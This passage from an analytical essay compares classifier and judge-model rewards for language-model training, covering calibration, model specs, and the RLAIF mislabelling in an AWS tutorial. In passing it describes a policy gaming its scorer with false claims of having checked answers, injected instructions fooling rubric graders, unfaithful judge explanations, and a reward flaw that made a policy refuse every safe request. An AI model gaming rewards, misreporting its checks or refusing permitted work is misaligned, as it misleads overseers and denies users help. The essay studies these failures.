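Dedicated classifiers can be overconfident too. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that even the best guards had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4 points on prompts and 11.4 on responses. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduced LLaDA-Guard, which had an average ECE of 8.75. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards in that paper, but their confidence was less reliable than LLaDA-Guard's.

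Neither classifiers nor judge models are better calibrated as such. Agnihotri and Kapoor made one of the fairer comparisons by giving each scorer the same 100 labelled examples for fitting a conversion to probabilities:

| Brier score (lower is better) | Skywork reward model, 8B | Judge using token probabilities, 27B | Judge with a trained output layer, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 0.217 | 0.222 | 0.184 |
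| JudgeBench | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.297 |
| RM-Bench | 0.079 | 0.219 | 0.160 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.153 | 0.215 | 0.214 |

The small reward model beat the ordinary judge on all four benchmarks, though only narrowly on PPE. The judge with a trained output layer did best on the top two benchmarks but worse than the reward model on the other two. Training and the type of question seem to matter more than whether the scorer is a classifier or a judge.

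### Calibration while the policy changes

A scorer is calibrated on a particular collection of text, but training moves the policy towards producing different text. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this kind of shift can worsen calibration even when accuracy is partly preserved.

One cause is a change in the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a scorer is calibrated on answers of which 36 per cent are correct, so an answer scored 0.60 has a 60 per cent chance of being correct. If only 17 per cent of the policy's answers are correct, that chance falls to about 35 per cent. If 70 per cent are correct, it rises to about 86 per cent. This happens even if the scorer separates correct answers from wrong ones as well as before.

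The policy can also learn to produce responses that the scorer overrates. Among 100 responses with a score of 0.80, perhaps 80 are correct and the other 20 share a trick, such as a confident but false claim to have checked the answer. On a problem the policy can't solve, an ordinary attempt might score 0.30, so using the trick raises the score by 0.50. As training makes the trick more common, the scores stay high while the share of correct answers falls.

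*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimization to this kind of shift. It proposes retraining the reward model with more weight on the old comparisons most relevant to the current policy. This improved the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses without new labels.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration during training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems for 100 steps, changing only the reward between runs. Two rewards came from the 27-billion-parameter judge, which never saw the correct answers. One used the judge's token probabilities and the other used its trained output layer. They calibrated both beforehand on 1,024 answers from other models.

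| Reward | ECE on the policy's answers | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Judge, token probabilities | 14.1 | 75.5% |
| Judge, trained output layer | 7.4 | 76.8% |
| Correct answers | – | 76.9% |

The trained output layer halved the calibration error, but the 1.3-point gain in accuracy could be due to chance (the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1). There was little room for a larger gain, since training on the correct answers did only 1.4 points better than training on the less calibrated judge's scores. In 57 per cent of groups, the policy's eight answers were all correct or all wrong, so a better ranking of correct over wrong answers couldn't help.

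The better-calibrated judge slightly underestimated the policy's accuracy throughout this run. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the policy usually got wrong, it overestimated accuracy, giving an average probability of 0.28 when 17 per cent of answers were correct. One would expect both errors from the change in the share of correct answers, which was 36 per cent in the calibration data.

On the hard problems, the judge's reward also included partial credit for correct steps. Correct answers received an average of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a difference of 0.32 instead of the 1 that a check against the correct answers would give. The training algorithm didn't divide by the standard deviation, so this smaller difference directly weakened the updates. The policy reached 74.1 per cent, compared with 75.3 per cent for one trained on the correct answers, though that gap could also be due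 to chance.

Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which built the judge with the trained output layer, and they ran each condition only once. They suggest recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. Repeating the hard-problem run with and without recalibration would test more directly whether calibration improves the policy, because recalibration would barely change how the judge ranks answers.

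## What can an outsider learn about the training goal?

An outsider can examine a reward by reading its criterion, running the scorer on new text, and checking whether the scores follow the criterion. Of AWS's two scorers, Claude has a written instruction as its criterion, which anyone can read, but it runs only on servers that its providers control. Anyone can download the other scorer, R4 Target, but its criterion is implicit in about 1.3 million labelled entries. With either scorer, someone still has to compare the scores with what the developer wanted.

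### The case for readable principles

Training with human feedback usually takes at least tens of thousands of labels, and developers often keep them private. Bai and colleagues argue that even public labels reveal little about the training goal, because nobody can summarise their combined effect. At a minute per comparison, 50,000 comparisons would take more than 100 eight-hour days to read, and the reader would still have to guess how a reward model generalises from them. Developers can't avoid choosing some principles for a model, even if they keep them hidden, so Bai and colleagues wrote theirs down and published them with their prompts. They had picked the 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and they recommend that a wider group redevelop them, which is much easier to discuss with a short list than with a dataset.

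The argument is right about labels, but it compares human labels with the written principles given to a judge model. Human annotators also work from written instructions, which a developer could publish, and a judge model also produces labels, which are no easier to read than human ones. Constitutional AI's principles covered only harmlessness, not helpfulness.

One advantage of a judge is that a reader can see exactly what instructions it received, whereas annotators' instructions tend to change during a project. Mu and colleagues, for example, describe auditing annotators' work each week to find gaps in the instructions and adding guidance where needed.

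Labels can also reveal things that aren't in the instructions. The human preferences that Williams analysed favoured sycophantic responses, though presumably nobody had told people to choose them.

### What a short principle leaves open

A principle such as "less harmful" can be easy to read and still leave most of the goal unstated, so Mu and colleagues proposed a more detailed policy. Their example covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and divides each area into requests to answer and requests to refuse. The model should write a story whose main character commits suicide, for example, but decline with empathy if a user asks for a method of suicide. A reader can look up both cases in the policy. With only "less harmful" to go on, the reader and the judge would both have to guess how the model should respond.

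People fill such gaps with their own assumptions too. In one of the OpenAI team's experiments, some annotators favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

Finer rules reduce this discretion but don't remove it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared the grades that three human examiners and three judge models gave to Thai bar exam essays. In one disputed case, all six identified the same missing citation, but the grading regulation didn't specify which band the answer belonged in. One examiner graded it strictly, the other two placed it in the upper band, and the three models' grades fell in the middle. The same split appeared in all three disputed cases.

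According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, 22 of 26 judge models in the Thai study scored in or near the majority reading, and none reproduced the stricter examiner's reading. Both readings were consistent with the regulation. If a developer used these judges as a reward, the policy would learn something close to the majority's standard, but nobody could have predicted which standard it would learn from the regulation alone.

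OpenAI had a similar problem with a much longer document, the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test in which a judge model receives the whole Spec along with a short rubric for each prompt. In one example, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Under the rubric, anything other than one haiku breaks the rules. According to Guo and Wolfe, the Spec should be enough in theory, but in practice the rubrics made the judge more accurate.

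Written rules may also omit the weight given to each rule. A reader who had only Mu and colleagues' rules could not have predicted how often the policy would give ideal refusals, because that depended heavily on the weights.

### What distillation can lose

Even precise rules can fail to affect the reward. When a developer distills rules into a reward model, the model learns only from labelled examples, so a rule affects it only if the examples show that rule often enough and in the right balance.

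Mu and colleagues' first set of human safety labels produced a policy that refused every safe request. They had asked annotators to collect four varied responses to each prompt and rate them from 1 to 7, but only a third of the safe prompts included a refusal as an example of a bad response. Over the whole dataset, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones, because refusing was correct for many of the unsafe prompts. The safety comparisons made up about 1 per cent of the reward model's data, but the imbalance was enough to cause the needless refusals.

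Someone who had read the annotators' instructions would have expected a policy that answers safe requests. The fault was in the mix of examples, and the researchers noticed it only after training a policy.

A judge model's labels could have the same gap, because distillation discards the written rules whether people or a model applied them. Rule Based Rewards avoid the problem by having the judge score each response during training, so a needless refusal loses reward as soon as the policy produces one. But the main experiments don't compare the same rules with and without distillation, so they can't show how much of the method's success comes from skipping distillation.

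A developer could measure the loss by having the judge and the distilled reward model score the same new responses. The test would need a separate set of responses for each rule, because the two might agree on 95 per cent of all responses and still differ on nearly every one that breaks a rare rule.

### Running the scorer

Running a scorer can expose preferences that nobody wrote down, and this is where R4 Target does best. Its weights are public, and its model card lists its training data, much of which is also public. The same text always gets the same logits, apart from tiny numerical differences between computers. An outsider can therefore take thousands of harmless sentences, change only the religion each one mentions, and measure how the reward changes. In Hugging Face's detoxification results, a Danish classifier seems to have scored English text by mistake. Outsiders can check this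 too, because the script, the models and both classifiers are public.

These tests cover only the texts someone thinks to try. They also require knowing which classifier the developer used and which of its outputs served as the reward.

An outsider's access to the scorer matters more than whether it is a classifier or a judge. A company can keep its classifier private, while anyone can download an open-weight judge such as gpt-oss-120b. If the developer also publishes the judge's instructions, an outsider can read the criterion and run the scorer, which is better access than R4 Target offers.

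A judge behind a commercial interface is harder to reproduce, because its provider can update it, change its settings or withdraw it. In the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the researchers didn't specify how much the judges should reason before answering, so each vendor's default applied. The default was medium for two judges and high on DeepSeek's own service. OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, did not document its default. Someone who later sent the same prompt to a model of the same name could unknowingly get a different amount of reasoning.

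To reproduce a reward from a judge whose model version is fixed, an outsider would still need both the prompt and the code that reads the judge's verdicts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examines how verdicts vary within a single judge when its version stays the same. When the researchers asked two judges for verdicts in plain text, their program failed to read about 24 per cent of one judge's answers, but it could read almost all of the other's. Some explanations ran past 4,000 tokens, which may have cut off the verdict at the end. Requiring a set output format eliminated the failures.

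The exact wording of the question can matter as well. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which GPT-4.1 decided five contested legal questions, with 2,000 rephrasings:

| Legal scenario | Rephrasings that flipped the verdict |
|---|---|
| First | At most 1.8% |
| Second | At most 3.0% |
| Third | 2–9% |
| Fourth | 28–52% |
| Fifth | 31–47% |

All five came from the most disputed kind of appeal, so verdicts on ordinary questions should be more stable. But if a developer publishes only a summary of the judge's instructions, outsiders may not be able to reproduce the judge's closest decisions.

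Publishing a safety classifier also lets attackers practise against it, much as Wen and colleagues trained a policy to evade toxicity detectors. This is a stronger reason to keep a classifier private when it is a live filter than when it is a training reward, because attackers interact with the trained policy and never have to get past the reward used to train it.

### Whether judges follow the rubric

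One way to test a judge is to ask for a score on each criterion and an overall verdict, then see how well the first predicts the second. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes this measure, which it calls schematic adherence. Its simpler version fits a weighted sum:

o = β₀ + Σ βⱼ · fⱼ + ε

Here o is the overall verdict, fⱼ is the judge's score on criterion j, βⱼ is the weight that best fits the data, β₀ is a constant and ε is the part of the verdict that the criteria don't explain. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, in case the criteria interact. The result is the higher of the two R² values, where R² is the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the criterion scores explain.

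*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* cites earlier results in which R² ranged from 0.10 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. The DeepSeek judge's own scores on the stated criteria therefore did not explain 90 per cent of the variation in its verdicts. That variation could come from an unstated preference or from chance. Scoring each response many times and averaging would help to separate the two, because chance variation would mostly cancel out.

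A high R² can mislead in the other direction, because a judge might form a general impression first and then score every criterion to match. Psychologists call this the halo effect in human raters. To avoid it, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* had its judges consider one criterion at a time in the main runs. If a program then adds up the separate scores with fixed weights, as in Rule Based Rewards, those scores fully determine the total, and the remaining test is whether each score is right.

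An LLM judge's score on one criterion can also change with the other criteria in the prompt, even when the response stays the same. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this "rubric interference."

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), for example, measures how well judge models' ratings separate explanations that pass an exact check from those that fail it. Language models explained why a request was denied, and the check tested whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. Three judge models each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a passing explanation gets a higher rating than a failing one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

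When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84 to 89 per cent of explanations a 4 or 5, and AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.62. Some of this gap is legitimate, because an explanation can give true reasons and still omit one that matters. But the ratings were also barely related to how faithful the explanations were. One judge, Luna, reached an AUROC of 0.96 when asked directly whether the named changes would work, so it was able to judge this but didn't do so when asked the broader question.

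Luna's rating of general quality had an AUROC of 0.94 when the same prompt also asked about the outcome, and 0.89 when the researchers asked about quality alone. The AUROC for the outcome question was about the same in both conditions. So a developer who publishes one criterion without the rest of the prompt may mislead outsiders about how the judge applies it.

*SoK* describes a Polish study of legal grading in which a judge model received an examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, then graded three judgments written by language models. The model gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three texts can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a judge model can have the right criteria and the correct analysis and still miss an error that decides the grade. Text in the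 response can also override the criteria. In another study that *SoK* cites, attacks that hid instructions in an answer succeeded against rubric-based graders 56.9 per cent of the time.

Rubrics may not be the most accurate way to use a judge. In JudgmentBench, a legal benchmark that *SoK* discusses, attorneys almost perfectly recovered the intended quality ranking of a set of answers when they compared pairs, but barely recovered it when they scored answers against rubrics. GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' rankings better when it compared pairs. A developer might therefore have to choose between a more accurate reward and one that is easier to inspect. The evidence for this trade-off is limited, though, because the researchers created the quality levels by prompting, which made all aspects of an answer better or worse together. Real answers are often strong on one issue and weak on another,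 and rubrics are designed to capture such differences.

### Whether written reasons explain the score

Bai and colleagues hoped that having judges reason in writing would make their decisions explicit. But written reasons are informative only if they describe what determined the score. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) studies this problem in judges of document summaries and reviews earlier evidence that written reasons often don't do this. Turpin and colleagues found that language models relied on hidden cues to answer questions and then left the cues out of their explanations. Chen and colleagues found that newer reasoning models also rarely mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

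Those models were answering questions, not scoring responses, but a similar test is easy to run on a judge. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two responses, their smallest judge often chose the same position both times, so position had decided the outcome. If such a judge said it chose each response for its clarity, at least one of those explanations would have missed the real cause.

An outsider can test a judge's stated reason for a score by changing the feature it mentions and scoring the reply again. If the stated reason for a low score is that the reply lectures the user, removing the lecture should raise the score. If the score doesn't change, the lecture probably wasn't the cause. Without access to the scorer, an outsider can't test the reasons in a published transcript this way, so the transcript is weaker evidence than it may seem.

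### What developers publish

Developers around the world have begun to publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI publish two of the most detailed. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing these documents.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) replaced an earlier list of principles with long explanations of the reasons for them. It runs to over 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026), so a reader can no longer take it in at a glance. In late 2025, before Anthropic published the document, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was part of the model's training.

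Anthropic says in its announcement that it uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude uses the text to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. Those rankings are AI feedback in the original sense. The announcement leaves out which version of Claude ranks the responses, what instructions it receives, whether a preference model learns from the rankings, and how much weight they carry relative to other rewards. Anthropic does warn of a gap "between intention and reality", and some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

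OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as guidance for situations that instructions don't address. The spec's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These values can conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

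The Spec deliberately leaves out training methods. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, calls it "an interface, not an implementation", because the methods may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. The article also explains that models fall short of the Spec because training can lag behind a new version and can't cover every situation, and because a model can learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), OpenAI still acknowledged a shortfall when it released the October version.

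Guo and Wolfe's test measures that shortfall. It has 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Spec, and GPT-5 Thinking rates each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7. A response counts as compliant if its median rating is 6 or 7. In March 2026, compliance ranged from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, which was grading its own responses. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since they don't reflect how important each prompt is or how often such situations arise.

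The test's judge is documented in more detail than either company's training scorers. But the test evaluates finished models, so a low score on one part of the Spec can't show whether the training reward ignored that part, whether it measured that part badly, or whether it measured it well but the model wasn't trained enough.

A developer could close some of this gap without releasing a scorer. Mu and colleagues published their grader's prompts, their code and the data for fitting the weights, and reported how accurately graders of four sizes judged the propositions. They kept the grader itself private and used a simplified policy, so outsiders can't reconstruct the reward for any OpenAI product, but can read each question the grader answered and see how often it was right.

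## Which claims go wrong when every machine-made reward is called RLAIF?

When a developer calls a reward RLAIF, readers may assume that earlier findings about RLAIF apply to it. Most of those findings come from language models that judged responses by written instructions, so they don't necessarily hold for a fixed classifier. The AWS tutorial, which AWS News (2025) dates to 4 April 2025, shows how easily a writer can confuse a classifier's reward with a language model's judgment.

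### The AWS tutorial

AWS introduces RLAIF through Lee and colleagues' experiments and Constitutional AI. It describes a language model that receives instructions in ordinary language and gives feedback on another model's responses. AWS reports that this feedback worked at least as well as human feedback for summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. It also lists as advantages that RLAIF allows fine-tuning without human annotations and "directly scales beyond human supervision".

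The worked example then uses R4 Target as the reward. The policy, either Llama 3.1 or Google's Flan-T5, summarises short conversations from a dataset that Anthropic published. PPO trains the policy to produce text with a high "not hate" logit. One heading calls R4 Target a "pre-trained LLM tuned to rate toxicity", although it is a small classifier that can't follow instructions.

AWS scores two test sentences with R4 Target and Claude, notes that both models return a single number, and concludes that either can be used for RLAIF. Either would work in the code, because PPO only needs a number. But Lee and colleagues tested prompted language models, so readers can't use their results to predict how a policy trained on a hate-speech classifier will turn out. The tutorial's printed training loop uses only R4 Target, so there is no training run with Claude's scores.

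The example doesn't fit AWS's own distinction between the methods either. AWS writes that RLHF and RLAIF differ mainly in how much human feedback goes into training the reward model. R4 Target learned from human labels, and AWS describes it as a model trained to predict the feedback human labellers would otherwise give, so by that measure the example is closer to RLHF.

### What the training loop rewards

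The printed loop runs for ten steps of 16 summaries each. AWS calls this illustrative and warns that so few steps may not bring significant improvement. Two details of the code also change what the reward measures.

The loop joins each prompt to its summary and has R4 Target score the whole text, so a hateful conversation can lower the score of a harmless summary. PPO's value function should partly correct for this effect, since it estimates the score from the prompt. But R4 Target can still miss an offensive sentence in a short summary when the conversation before it is long and harmless.

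The loop also takes whichever score comes first in the classifier's output. Christian, in *Mistake in Lab 3 training loop*, a forum thread about similar code from an online course, pointed out that the output lists the higher-scoring category first. For one toxic text, the "hate" logit was 2.82 and the "not hate" logit was −3.16. The reward should have been −3.16, but taking the first score gives 2.82. The loop in effect computes

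r = max(a, b)

where a is the "not hate" logit and b the "hate" logit. Once a text is in the "hate" category, the policy earns more by making it more hateful.

Another participant in the thread replied that almost all of the course's samples were non-toxic, so the mistake would have had little effect there. It may matter more for AWS, because Anthropic's dataset includes conversations about harmful topics and the loop scores the conversation along with the summary. R4 Target may well classify some of these texts as "hate" whatever the policy writes.

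### How AWS tests the result

AWS measures toxicity on ten samples before training and ten after, using R4 Target, the classifier that also supplied the reward. This is the same circular test that Hugging Face's software makes easy, though AWS mentions that a developer could use a different classifier for evaluation.

The trained policy's published outputs are partly incoherent. One conversation is about how to teach a child to skim a text, and the policy's summary is "Start the game by creating an interface online." In another, the assistant says that babies should start solid food at around six months, but the summary gives five months. The outputs before training are no better, so ten steps of PPO probably didn't cause the problem. But nothing in either summary would lead R4 Target to score it low.

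AWS describes its goal as lowering toxicity "for a given level of helpfulness", yet neither the reward nor the test measures helpfulness. The only protection is the drift penalty, which at best keeps the policy close to a starting model that already wrote poor summaries. The same tutorial includes a template for a judge model that rates summaries from 1 to 5 for accuracy, coherence and coverage. A judge with those instructions would have been much more likely to detect both faults.

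### The same label in other projects

DanielSc4's code repository *RewardLM* does the same. It uses PPO with R4 Target, calls this RLAIF, and says that the process "removes the human component from the loop". But the same page's description of R4 Target mentions about 40,000 entries "generated and labelled by trained annotators". The full training set also included several hundred thousand entries from older datasets. The repository's toxicity meter uses a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier by default, apparently R4 Target.

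In *Let the Models Respond*, the research paper that links to this code, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) are more careful. They call the method "RL from model feedback", name the classifier and cite the project that produced its data. They tested the trained policies with Perspective API, which had not supplied the reward. On 5,549 prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, toxic completions fell by roughly a fifth to a quarter for two models. Perspective is also a toxicity classifier and may share some of R4 Target's mistakes, but its scores are better evidence than a second score from R4 Target.

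Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF*, put the label in their title. They trained a model to write replies to hate speech and describe their "RLAIF pipeline" as inspired by Constitutional AI. The reward is the average of three scores from pretrained classifiers:

r = ⅓ · [(1 − PC)/2 + AQ + (1 − T)]

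PC measures whether the reply supports the hateful statement, on a scale from −1 to 1. AQ measures the quality of the argument, and T measures toxicity. Hengle and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues' finding that RLAIF can match earlier methods without human annotators, but their own reward comes from a different kind of scorer, with no language model comparing responses or reading principles.

Their results don't depend on that citation, because 35 experts also ranked the replies. The experts judged the final policy's arguments more effective than those of the version without reinforcement learning 81 per cent of the time, although the automatic score for argument quality rose only from 0.815 to 0.824. The human evaluation is good evidence that this classifier reward worked for this task, but it isn't evidence about judge models.

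### When a classifier counts as human feedback

Other researchers use almost the same kind of reward and call it RLHF. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected new human feedback on long answers to factual questions, marking which part of an answer was irrelevant, false or incomplete. For detoxification, they collected no new feedback and used Perspective's toxicity score as the reward. They explain that Perspective learned from millions of human-labelled comments, none of which came from the policy.

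Their detoxification experiment asks whether a policy learns faster from a score after every sentence than from one score at the end. The reward for sentence j is the drop in toxicity when the policy adds it:

rⱼ = P(y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) − P(y₁ … yⱼ)

P is Perspective's score for the text so far. If a three-sentence response scores 0.05, 0.40 and 0.35 after each successive sentence, and an empty text counts as 0, the sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.35 and +0.05. They add up to −0.35, which is minus the toxicity of the whole response. Both versions of the reward therefore favour the same responses overall, but the sentence rewards give the policy the largest penalty for the second sentence, which raised the score most.

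The highest toxicity score among four outputs fell, on average, from 0.192 to 0.130 with one score per response and to 0.081 with a score for each sentence. The comparison between the two versions is fair because both use the same scorer, Perspective. But Perspective also supplied the test scores, so the overall fall has the same weakness as AWS's test. Citing the 0.081 as a benefit of fine-grained human feedback would also misidentify the source of the feedback, because no person marked a toxic sentence in any of the policy's outputs, and it is the question-answering experiment that supports the paper's title.

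Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, went further and described training on a word list as RLHF. The list, VADER, gives each word a sentiment rating from −4 to +4, averaged over ten human annotators. The reward adds up the ratings V of all the words in a text s, divides by five and limits the result:

r(s) = clip(⅕ · Σ V(word), −10, +10)

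A word rated +3 adds 0.6, so a movie review that used such a word 17 times would reach the maximum, whatever else it contained. The formula ignores word order, so "good" adds the same amount in "not good" as it does on its own.

Marks and colleagues studied whether a model's internal activity reveals the feedback it trained on. A word list suits this well because the exact feedback for every word is known. But success with it shows that a probe can recover word ratings, which is much easier than recovering people's preferences between whole responses. The researchers added two tasks with pairs of preferred and rejected responses to get closer to real RLHF.

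| Project | Reward | Source of the judgements | Name for the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's tutorial | R4 Target | People | RLAIF |
| *RewardLM* | R4 Target | People | RLAIF |
| Scalena and colleagues | R4 Target | People | RL from model feedback |
| Wu and colleagues, detoxification | Perspective API | People | RLHF |
| Marks and colleagues, sentiment | VADER word list | People | RLHF |

The term RLHF is easier to defend here because the labels came from people. But readers usually take "human feedback" to mean that people judged responses from the model or a similar one. Someone comparing "RLHF" and "RLAIF" results across detoxification studies could end up comparing two classifiers, Perspective and R4 Target, and reporting the difference as one between people and machines.

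### "No human labels were needed"

The claim that the reward is free of human labels is often true of a single training run. Nobody labels anything while R4 Target scores a policy's responses. But the same is true when a developer downloads an RLHF reward model that someone else trained, and few people would call that reward free of human labels.

Direct RLAIF supports a stronger version of the claim, that nobody has ever labelled responses by the criterion in question. Even then, the judge model learned from text that people wrote and often from human ratings on other tasks. Constitutional AI supports the claim for harmlessness but not for helpfulness, where people made all the comparisons.

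It is a mistake to conclude that a method needs no labels because one run needed no new ones. The mistake becomes expensive when the goal changes, because a new classifier needs new labelled examples. A developer who budgeted from AWS's list of advantages would have left out the cost of those examples.

The opposite mistake is to treat a fault in human labels as a fault of judge models. Annotators have often labelled harmless African-American English as toxic, and classifiers trained on those labels learned to do the same. A judge model might have a similar bias, since it also learned from human text, but someone would have to test it.

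### "AI feedback matches human feedback"

The best evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback is Lee and colleagues' comparison, which found this for a large judge model on summaries and dialogue. But the two can also match when neither works. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither method meaningfully improved on the baseline once the researchers had corrected for length. Training on both kinds of label together was no better than training on human labels alone, although Lee and colleagues think other ways of combining them might help.

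To apply this result to its example, AWS would need to show that a policy trained on R4 Target's scores performs about as well as one trained on a judge model's labels. That is unlikely for summaries, because R4 Target isn't designed to tell an accurate summary from an inaccurate one. AWS also cites Lee and colleagues for using a separate reward signal for each quality, such as conciseness or toxicity, but in the summarisation prompt Lee and colleagues print, one judge considers coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality together. The separate preference models that Williams trained are closer to what AWS describes.

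Citing Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiment as evidence that "AI feedback" is worse than human feedback would be just as wrong. In that experiment, a product-review classifier did worse than human labels, but a judge model with instructions for the actual task might have done much better.

### "The method scales beyond human supervision"

Scaling can mean scoring more responses than people have time to read. Any automatic scorer can do this, including R4 Target, an RLHF reward model and VADER. Scaling can also mean scoring work that people can't judge reliably, the sense that matters for AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In this context, AWS calls RLAIF "superalignment" and suggests that it could keep systems helpful and harmless as their abilities pass human level.

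A fixed classifier gives little support for the second meaning, because it is trained to predict what its annotators would say. It can be more reliable than a single annotator. If each of three annotators is independently right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, and a classifier that learned to predict the majority perfectly would be right more often than any one of them. But taking the majority only helps with random mistakes. If nearly all annotators miss the same subtle error, the majority label is wrong, and the classifier learns to miss the error too.

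A judge model has a better chance of scaling to harder tasks, since it could know things that the people using it don't. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) says only that AI feedback "promises" this scalability. Lee and colleagues' experiments show that a judge model can replace people on tasks that people can judge. They can't show whether it also works on tasks that people can't judge, because people had to evaluate the finished policies.

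The strongest case comes from formal proof checkers, which can verify proofs that nobody has the time or ability to follow. Most authors treat rewards like this as RLVR, but *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) defines RLAIF broadly enough to include "rule-based systems". A reader using that definition could take success with proof checkers as evidence that judge models or hate-speech classifiers scale the same way. But a proof checker is reliable because mathematical proof has exact rules, and there are no such rules for identifying hate speech or judging helpfulness.

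### "The training goals are written down"

The claim that people can read the reward's goal holds for a judge model when the developer publishes its instructions. AWS publishes the instructions it gives Claude, which set the goal as a toxicity rating between −5 and +5. The reward code for R4 Target contains only two category names. Annotators had written guidelines for part of the classifier's training data, but the classifier never receives those guidelines, and its outputs don't always match them.

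*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* defines RLAIF as feedback grounded in a human-written constitution. This is accurate for Constitutional AI, but it would mislead a reader about AWS's example, where the reward has no principles behind it. Even some judge models are given few written criteria. Lee and colleagues tried two styles of instruction, and in one they essentially asked the judge which response was better, leaving nearly all of the standard to the judge.

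Classifiers and preference models don't reveal their criteria, but calling all AI feedback a black box for that reason is the reverse error. When the instruction given to an AI judge is published, readers can see the criteria it was told to apply, though how the judge interprets them still needs testing.

VADER is the easiest of these rewards to inspect, because every word's rating is public and anyone can calculate a text's score by hand. So a reward can have a completely explicit goal without using AI feedback, and that goal can still be a poor one.

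### What recent surveys and documents do

Most of the recent overviews avoid AWS's mistake. Liu, Shi and Sun limit RLAIF to feedback from "capable language models" and warn that a judge's bias or overconfidence can distort training. Tie (2025), in *Large Language Models Post-training*, also limits it to feedback from large language models. But Tie describes AI labels as independent of human resources, which is too strong for Constitutional AI's mixed labels. A table in the same survey lists GRPO under AI feedback, although GRPO is a training algorithm that works with any reward.

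*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) has one of the clearest divisions of reward types. It reserves RLAIF for rewards from a language model that reasons before it scores, and puts single-score reward models under RLHF and deterministic checks under RLVR.

AWS's later usage is also clearer, and R4 Target counts as neither RLAIF nor RLVR under it. *RFT*, an AWS documentation page for the same SageMaker platform, uses RLAIF when another language model judges responses by "a natural language reward prompt" and RLVR when a program computes the reward by checking an answer.

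*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) includes both general models such as GPT-4 and "specialized classifiers targeting toxicity, bias, or factual inaccuracies" among its AI evaluators. It then describes AI evaluators in general as more consistent than people, citing Lee and colleagues, who tested language models but not such classifiers. Even their smallest language model was far from consistent, often changing its choice when they swapped the order of the responses. The survey does distinguish the use of written principles, treating Constitutional AI as a special form of RLAIF.

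The same survey models the difference between the two kinds of feedback mathematically:

R_human(x) = R\*(x) + ε

R_AI(x) = R\*(x) + δ(x)

R\* is the true reward, ε is random error that averages zero, and δ(x) is a bias that depends on the text. If people's ratings have a random error of 1 point, the average of 25 ratings has a typical error of 0.2 points. Running the same classifier on the same text 25 times gives the same error every time. Patel describes human feedback as noisy but fairly unbiased, and AI feedback as consistent but biased.

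These formulas describe the difference between fresh human ratings and a fixed scorer better than they describe the difference between people and AI. R4 Target learned from people, yet its error is a fixed δ(x), as is the error of an ordinary RLHF reward model. People can also share a bias that averaging doesn't remove, so human feedback needs its own δ(x). A developer who trusted the formulas might choose a classifier trained on human labels, believing that its errors would average out.

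### What a paper should state

A reader can avoid most of these mistakes if a paper states five things about its reward:

1. **The scorer.** This includes the model's name and version, the text it receives, and which of its outputs becomes the reward.
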